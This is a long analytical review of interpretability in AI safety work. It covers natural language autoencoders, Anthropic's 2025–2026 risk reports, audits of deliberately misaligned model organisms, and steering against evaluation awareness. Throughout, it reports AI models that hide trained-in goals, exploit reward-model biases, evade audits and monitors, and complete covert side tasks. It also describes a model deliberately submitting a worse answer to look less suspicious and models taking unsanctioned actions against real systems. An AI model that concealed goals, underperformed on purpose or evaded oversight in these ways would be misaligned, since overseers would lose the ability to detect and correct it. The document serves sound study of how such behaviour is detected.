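A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a model's activations into a few sentences of English. These descriptions can include things that nobody thought to look for, whereas a deception probe tests only for something its makers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and its results. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and they have helped auditors uncover a hidden goal that the auditors almost never found without them. But NLA training does not reward true descriptions, and nobody has a theory that predicts when the descriptions are true.

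### How the two modules learn

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, along with a fixed request to describe it, and writes a short text. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the text and *ĥ(z)* the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

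$$\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2.$$

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An NLA that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and one that rebuilds every activation perfectly scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the reconstruction error only through the words it chooses, so it must be trained with reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

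Suppose an activation comes from a poem about a rabbit. The word "rabbit" will help the reconstructor, but so would "florb" if the two modules had come to use it for such activations. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They first train both modules on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, and during this stage they penalise the verbaliser for departing from the style it learned in the warm start. These measures keep the text readable but do not test whether it is true.

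*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) shows how a false statement can go uncorrected. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction will be just as good whether the second half is true, false or missing. The second half matters more in a safety case because it describes what the model is doing.

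### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks with known answers, such as working out a user's gender or occupation from the descriptions. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus NLA improved from 83% to 86%. It did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful NLA. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

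Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than on a secret code.

A steering experiment provides some causal evidence too. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This shows that the description pointed to something that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the model was "planning", since a direction that only promotes the word "mouse" could have the same effect.

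### Finding a hidden goal

The most impressive result comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. Its makers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reasons. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

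Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents either, but the researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model, whose weights already reflected those documents.

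A win rate of 12% to 15% is useful to an auditor looking for leads, but it is far too low to support a claim that a goal is absent, because at least 85% of audits missed a goal known to be present. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, one unsuccessful audit lowers that only to about 9%. Twenty unsuccessful audits would be much stronger evidence if their failures were independent, because at a 13% win rate all twenty would miss a goal that was present only about 6% of the time.

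But the failures may well have a common cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone auditing a new model would not know which layer to choose, and twenty audits of the wrong layer could all fail for the same reason. The NLAs the team tested on the three ordinary Claude models all read activations from two-thirds of the way through.

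### Suspicions that Claude did not mention

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

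To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if a grading model found evidence of awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Nobody can observe what the model really suspected, so they checked the measure in three other ways:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, but stayed below 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.
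- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The three checks make it very unlikely that the descriptions are random. Šekrst and Geld object that the checks do not show that the model believes it is being tested, because an activation that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would also pass. The grading rules make this objection more serious, since one description that counted as aware described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model could recognise that format without believing it was being tested, just as a student practising at home can recognise an old exam paper without believing that she is sitting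 the exam.

The steering check is also limited because the researchers added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The check is a useful positive control, since it shows that the verbaliser can report evaluation-related content that someone has put there, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser correctly reports a suspicion the model formed without steering.

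The percentages are also hard to interpret because they depend on how many descriptions are read per transcript. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of containing a suspicious phrase, 26% of transcripts would have at least one such description when 50 were read, and 45% would when 100 were read, without any change in the model. The researchers acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, and even tokens right beside a written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

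A better test would need a label for each prompt showing whether the model recognised an evaluation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create such labels in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tested whether other methods could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Ten probes, 22 readouts from a tool called the Jacobian Lens, and several versions of an activation oracle all failed to predict it reliably, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The study did not test NLAs. If an NLA predicted the symbol, that would be evidence of a kind that Anthropic's three checks cannot provide, though only for a model that had learned to signal its suspicions.

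### Invented details

The method's most important fault, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, is that the descriptions often contain false details. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of the Opus NLA's claims as 64% for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for other details. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, and give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens.

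The paper lists other limits. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible to put into words. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so monitoring a model throughout training would take too much compute.

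Independent researchers have since tested whether a good reconstruction score shows that an NLA's claims are accurate. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, one NLA's warm start used summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with an ordinary warm start, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. One likely reason for the first NLA's high FVE is that the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

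The experiment used a small model and less data than Anthropic's. Training did remove some nonsense. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the NLA soon stopped repeating it, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about a particular activation. A falsehood that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with.

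*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLAs' claims. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate. Their alternative training method slowed this increase but still did not reward truth directly.

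A claim that the text does not support can still be true of the model. The Oxford study did not appear in the misaligned model's conversations, but a mention of it was what the auditors needed. Invented details are therefore hard to filter out, because a rule that discarded everything absent from the text would also discard the hidden knowledge that auditors hope to find.

Two other studies tested individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. The true share may be higher, because the test is not very sensitive. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It picked the right description over one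 from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the other description differed only in one false claim, it picked the original 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reconstructor could compare its answer with the real activation, which a human reader cannot do. Both studies used small models and tested claims about the text, so they do not show how accurate NLAs are about a model's goals or beliefs.

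### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, as well as exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. They then tested the oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

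Oracles are convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, rewording a question could move the scores by ten percentage points. Asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no such hint, so if it mentions Russian while the model reads an English prompt, that is better evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian than an oracle's "yes" when asked directly.

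Both tools may also report their own inferences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion, in which an oracle rebuilds the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the original input. This is a serious possibility for evaluation awareness, because the verbaliser is a copy of a model that is good at recognising tests. It might detect a multiple-choice chemistry question in the activation and add the idea of a benchmark itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely with an NLA than with a follow-up question to the model, because the verbaliser sees only one activation.

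### When agreement counts as evidence

Anthropic responds to these doubts by using another method to confirm what an NLA suggests. This helps less if the other method could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that each of two methods reports a hidden suspicion in 80% of the cases where a model has one and in 20% of the cases where it does not. A single positive report multiplies the odds of a suspicion by 4, and two positive reports multiply them by 16 if the methods err independently. Now suppose that in a share *c* of cases both methods respond to the same cue and therefore always agree. Two positive reports then multiply the odds by

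$$\frac{0.8c+0.8^2(1-c)}{0.2c+0.2^2(1-c)},$$

which is only 6 when *c* is one half. Starting from even odds, the probability of a suspicion rises to 94% with independent methods, 86% with half-shared ones and 80% with methods that always agree.

A developer can estimate *c* by counting how often the methods are wrong together on cases with known answers. Without such cases, the developer has to understand what causes each method's errors, and corroboration was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. Regnault's two air thermometers agreed closely but could still have shared an error caused by the air. Similarly, an NLA, a probe and a steering vector for evaluation awareness could all agree because all three respond to prompts that look artificial.

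Anthropic's methods could share errors in many ways. The verbaliser and reconstructor begin as copies of the model they describe. Claude models wrote the warm-start summaries, graded the descriptions, made the prompts more realistic and carried out the audits. The researchers marked samples by hand to reduce the risk of grading errors. They also found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but this is weak evidence about a model's reasoning, because both tools can pick up the topic of the text.

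Dingeto shows that replacing one part of the system can expose some shared errors. In small artificial tests, verbalisers and reconstructors that had trained together came to rely on false wording as a private code. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected reconstruction. The test needed a second reconstructor that had never learned the code, but no theory of how the code arose. Denamganaï found no sign of such a code in the released NLA.

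Two cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 have better corroboration than the evaluation-awareness result. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples are evidence independent of the NLA, so errors in its descriptions don't affect them. Retraining without them would further test whether they caused the problem.

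In the other case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it later outweighed a feature for the calculator's result. This method is less independent than a search of the training data because, like the NLA, it relies on the model's activations. But it estimates influence on the answer, which plays no part in the NLA's training.

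### Leads and conclusions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, where mistakes have minor consequences. If a search of the training data had found nothing, it would have ended the Russian investigation without harming the safety case.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the same authors, raises doubts about how much NLAs add even here. It studied odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent asked to predict whether such changes would affect a model's behaviour did no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both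 the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

This may explain why NLAs did better in the audit of the misaligned model. A hidden goal that someone trained into a model can show up as a strange topic the conversation never raised. Ordinary mistakes have causes that are already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which one matters. Nobody knows whether a hidden goal that arose naturally would look more like a trained-in goal or an ordinary mistake.

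Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the published case studies, including the Russian answers and the rigged calculator. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have helped the researchers choose which guess to check first. A fair test of this would compare investigators who used the NLA with investigators who had only a list of Claude's guesses.

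Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to confirm every hypothesis is easiest to follow where it matters least. Researchers can look for faulty data or rerun a prompt with different variable names, but they cannot look up whether a model secretly believed it was being tested or has a goal that nobody gave it. A developer who cites an NLA's description as evidence in those cases has to defend the description itself, and errors that later checks would have caught remain in the argument.

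## Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer or users. The reports resemble the safety case that Grosse sketched in 2024, but they concern models in daily use. The central claim in Grosse's sketch depended on a monitor that read the model's features, whereas Anthropic relies mainly on how its models behave and what they are incapable of doing, and uses interpretability to check whether they might be hiding something.

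### The pilot and the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's first report was practice for obligations it expected to face under its scaling policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage from models like Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not hide its reasoning well, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

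Anthropic (2025) did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way" for this assessment because it thought Opus 4 was limited enough to assess without them. To fool the whole assessment, the model would have had to recognise hundreds of simulated situations as tests, behave well in all of them, and never mention its reasons. Anthropic considered this implausible for a model that still made basic arithmetic errors. It said it would have wanted more evidence from the model's internals if it had not already released similar models, and it expected interpretability to give firmer assurance once models became better at undermining tests. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence, and then agreed with the conclusion.

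Interpretability played a larger part in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The report's argument against dangerous goals rested on three claims: that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce them, that its assessment had found no evidence of them, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic considered none of these claims sufficient alone. Interpretability contributed to the second and third.

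Anthropic acknowledged that "we do not yet have a sufficient understanding of our models' internal states" to reach a definitive verdict by studying the model in isolation. It compared this to the situation with humans, for whom neuroscience is "not yet at the point of being able to rule out deception", and therefore looked for agreement among several kinds of evidence. The comparison is only partly fair. Employers hire people without examining their brains, but they know a great deal about how dishonest employees behave and get caught. Anthropic had only a few years' experience of earlier models, with no known case among them of the kind of goal it was looking for.

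The internal evidence matters most for a model that never misbehaves, even months after release, because it might be caught. This is the one scenario in which evidence from inside the model could do something that behavioural tests cannot. Such a model would behave well, so more good behaviour would not help rule it out. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model would arrive at this strategy without earlier models failing visibly first. It also took some reassurance from the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

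Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) discussed sabotage under the same headings. It covered the whole company and also dealt with chemical and biological weapons.

### What several person-weeks of investigation can find

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6 without a fixed plan, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think they would likely have caught misalignment that stayed inactive in the contexts they studied.

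Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview and appeared in April, offers a rough way to measure this difference. A model's misalignment is more "coherent" the larger the share of possible inputs that set off computations we would call misaligned, if we had perfect interpretability. Nobody can measure this share, but it helps to explain Anthropic's judgement. Let κ be the share, and let *r* be the probability that researchers recognise such a computation when they come across one. If they examine *n* inputs chosen at random, and each chance to notice is independent, they will miss the problem with probability

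$$(1-\kappa r)^n.$$

Suppose a goal is active on half of all inputs and researchers recognise it in only one in ten of those cases. After 100 inputs, the chance that they have missed it is 0.6%. If the goal is instead active on one input in a million, researchers with a perfect tool still have a 99% chance of missing it after 10,000 inputs. A better theory of the tool would hardly change the second result, because the researchers are unlikely to test an input that activates the goal. A method that worked from the model's weights, without running the model on particular inputs, might avoid this problem.

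For broad goals, the conclusion depends entirely on *r*. Anthropic based its "likely" on the field's success in explaining a wide range of phenomena in models and its usefulness in earlier assessments and exercises, but gave no measured detection rate. The closest figure comes from the experiment with natural language autoencoders, in which AI auditors using the tool found a planted goal 12% to 15% of the time. Human specialists with several weeks and a full set of tools should do better, but nobody has measured how much better.

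How much a clean result from such an investigation should reassure a reviewer depends on the investigation's chance of catching a problem. If "likely" means a 75% chance of catching a broad goal, finding nothing lowers a 4% suspicion to about 1%. If the chance of catching a context-dependent problem is 20%, finding nothing lowers a 4% suspicion only to 3.2%. Both calculations assume that the investigation never flags a model that has no problem.

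### Steering against evaluation awareness

In its second use of interpretability, which it calls realism steering, Anthropic experimented on the tests themselves. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse.

A simple way to find a direction for the suspicion is to record a model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and take the difference between the two averages:

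$$v=\bar a_{\text{test}}-\bar a_{\text{real}}.$$

Researchers then steer the model away from *v* and compare its behaviour with and without the steering.

Tim Hua and colleagues tested this kind of steering in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which Anthropic cites. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it believed it was being evaluated, and taught it that a particular cue always meant an evaluation. They took their steering direction from the original model, before this training. Steering along it made the trained model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues could tell that the method had worked because they had created the difference in behaviour and knew what the model did in each setting.

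For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering directions from several sources and ran most of the evaluations its argument depended on with and without them. For Mythos Preview, it reported that steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which matter more for sabotage.

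These results have at least three possible explanations. Mythos Preview may have had no hidden tendency to deceive. The steering may have failed to remove its suspicion that it was being tested. Or the steering may have removed that suspicion from only some decisions. The model cooperated more with misuse, so the steering had some effect, but this does not show that the model believed the tests were real. The steering direction may also have carried some ordinary caution, as with the earlier steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with the same strength in random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

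Anthropic acknowledged that the main weakness was a lack of direct evidence that realism steering would reliably reveal hidden misalignment in the extreme or adversarial situations where it needed the method. Nobody had shown that the results of Hua and colleagues applied to Anthropic's settings, and Anthropic had not used steering in its most realistic audits. If steering had an 80% chance of exposing hidden misalignment, finding none would lower a prior probability of 5% to about 1%, but if the chance was 10%, the probability would fall only to about 4.5%. Anthropic's evidence does not show which detection rate is closer to the truth.

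An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose steering raises the rate of deception from 2% to 6% in half the scenarios, where the model had been behaving especially well, and lowers it from 10% to 6% in the other half, where the model had been treating the task as a harmless exercise. The overall rate stays at 6%. The second effect is possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Believing they were in a test seems to have made them more reckless.

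### When a model suspects almost every test

Models now suspect they are being tested often enough to limit the alternatives to steering. In the 2025 pilot, Opus 4 showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the conversations from Anthropic's automated audit. Researchers could compare those conversations with the rest and saw little difference in behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

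The two figures do not show a nineteenfold rise, because they come from different tests and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. But at 96%, researchers with 1,000 transcripts would have only 40 in which the model showed no suspicion, and those 40 would probably be unusual in other ways. Researchers can therefore no longer learn much by comparing the two groups. They have to change the model's suspicion, by making the tests more realistic or by steering.

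According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Steering is meant to distinguish between these explanations, but it could settle the disagreement only if both sides already had good reason to think it worked on those models.

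### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Anthropic's best evidence that its audits work comes from model organisms. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the first exercise, in which four teams searched for a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and a search of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data.

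Later exercises used different models, auditors and standards of success.

| Exercise | Models with a deliberate flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | One Haiku 3.5 model, trained hard to conceal its goal | Three of four human teams found the goal |
| Automated auditors, 2025 | Sonnet 3.5 with ten odd behaviours, each set up by a prompt | An AI auditor working alone found seven |
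| Natural emergent misalignment, 2025 | Four Sonnet 4 variants, made with realistic versions of Anthropic's own training | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
| Overt saboteurs, 2026 | Three Sonnet 4.5 variants with no training in concealment | A person with an AI auditor identified all three and cleared two harmless models |
| Audit evasion, reported April 2026 | One model trained to evade audits | The audit missed it |

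Anthropic wrote in its April update that auditing had succeeded in every exercise before the last one, but its footnote gives the result as seven out of ten. One of the three misses was relevant to sabotage because the model deliberately did poor research in a way that was easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

Anthropic's separate monitoring tools detected the behaviour that the last audit missed. Anthropic thinks the miss fits its view that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. This explanation is reasonable and adds to what is known about the audit's limits. It also means that a clean audit applies only to how people use the model now. Anthropic accepts that a model with this flaw could begin to cause harm if the company's internal use of it changed.

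Across the exercises in the table, auditors found 15 of 19 flawed models or behaviours, or 79%, if the first exercise counts as one success. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 94%. This pooled figure does not describe the detection rate of any real audit.

One problem is that the successes differ in kind. In the first exercise, auditors had to work out what objective the model was pursuing and why. In the third, the automated audit only had to rank a flawed model below a comparison model. A brief manual review then found highly concerning deception in all four flawed models, but also lesser problems in all four comparison models. An auditor facing a single new model has no comparison model with a known answer.

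The cases are also far from a random sample of the models Anthropic is worried about. In two of the exercises, researchers deliberately made the flaw especially hard to find, and the audits found it in one of them. In the other 17, auditors found it 14 times. Another 81 successes on easy cases would raise the overall success rate to 96% without providing any more evidence about whether audits would catch a model that was trying to avoid detection.

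The results within an exercise may not be independent either. The four Sonnet 4 variants came from similar training, so a method that works on one is likely to work on the others. Aviation engineers require an inspection method to find 29 out of 29 cracks of a single size before they credit it with a modest detection rate. The largest exercise here had ten cases, including three misses.

A further problem is that most of these exercises did not test interpretability. Some teams in the first exercise used sparse autoencoders, but the second and third exercises relied on an automated audit of behaviour. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the researchers who spent several weeks studying the internals of Opus 4.6 would have found a hidden goal. All the models in the first four exercises were also weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had not repeated every exercise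 with its newest tools and most capable models.

### The August 2026 report and METR's review

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment of a kind nobody has yet discovered is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each alone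 makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Interpretability had its own heading in February but no longer does, though this may only be a change of layout. It would most naturally belong to the alignment assessment.

Combining four moderate arguments into a strong one is sound if they do not all fail together. Suppose that two of them each halve the odds of hidden misalignment and the other two each reduce the odds to a fifth. Together they reduce the odds a hundredfold. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the models have much stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that all four arguments would then be worthless. The combined factor becomes

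$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 1=0.109,$$

which is only about a ninefold reduction. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its argument, along with evaluation awareness being more prevalent than it believes.

Interpretability could be especially valuable here if, as Grosse assumed, models cannot disguise their own activations, because an argument based on activations might then hold when the others failed. But that argument would have to be strong enough to matter by itself, and Anthropic has not yet measured how often examining activations would detect the problem.

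*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August argument on behalf of METR. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

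Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

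A positive control is meant to answer the doubt about whether the methods would reveal a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues could still agree with the conclusion because they judged that the models were not capable enough to do the worst things. They did not rely on the interpretability evidence and would probably agree without it.

METR had also relied on evidence about capabilities earlier in the year, when it examined two versions of the Opus 4.6 report with unredacted access (METR, 2026). Its own evidence included measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, which informed its view of the model's capabilities.

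### Which conclusions would survive without it

The pilot's conclusion would not change, since Anthropic reached it without significant use of interpretability. The main conclusion about Opus 4.6 would probably still hold, though with somewhat less confidence. Anthropic treated the evidence from before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and the model's limited capabilities as important to the argument, and interpretability was only part of the alignment findings. Anthropic's conclusion about context-dependent misalignment would hardly change, because it had never expected the interpretability work to detect much of it.

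For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set out its reasoning clearly enough to check. Its assessment had found no hidden dangerous tendencies, which meant that the model had none, that it had concealed them, or that the assessment had not included the situations that would bring them out. Anthropic's reasons for doubting the last two explanations don't depend on interpretability. It considered concealment unlikely because the model had done badly on tests of keeping secrets and reasoning covertly, and it considered missed situations less likely because the assessment included a great deal of real use inside the company.

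Removing realism steering would weaken two narrower conclusions. Extreme and adversarial situations are rare in real use, so Anthropic relied on artificial audits to cover them, and it believed the results partly because of the steering. Without steering, a reviewer would have less reason to rule out that the model behaved well only for the audits. Anthropic would also lose its only direct evidence about the possibility that a model never misbehaves because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

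The surviving arguments also depend on tests. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote out long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. A plan that needed two such successes in a row would work about once in 700 attempts if the two successes were independent. But Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably tell that these tasks are tests, and cannot rule out that the model did badly on purpose. In a different capability test, the model deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

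Researchers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, but this evidence has become less reliable because a technical error let the programs that assign rewards see that reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. Training may therefore have taught the model something about what its reasoning should look like. Anthropic reports no similar error involving tools that monitor activations, so their readings were free of this problem, although nobody had yet shown that they would reveal deliberate underperformance.

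## Compact proofs and the dispute over how much theory to pursue

None of the interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk reports is a proof, the highest of the five grades of understanding. Researchers have reached that grade only for very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) performed its task, then used this knowledge to shorten a proof of its accuracy.

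### Finding the largest of four numbers

The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting weights, and on average the models answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

The proofs give a guarantee of the form

$$\text{accuracy}\ge b.$$

A program computes the bound *b* from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that *b* cannot exceed the true accuracy. The amount of computation counts as the length of the proof. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation but is useless. At the other extreme, researchers can run the model on every input to get its exact accuracy. This works for 16.8 million inputs, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

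A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the model handles them alike. Gross and colleagues found one by studying a single model. The model gives each number about 3.4 times the weight it would give the next number down, then copies the numbers towards its output in proportion to their weights. A number ten below the largest gets about 1/230,000 of the largest number's weight, so it hardly affects the answer, and the order of the numbers hardly matters either.

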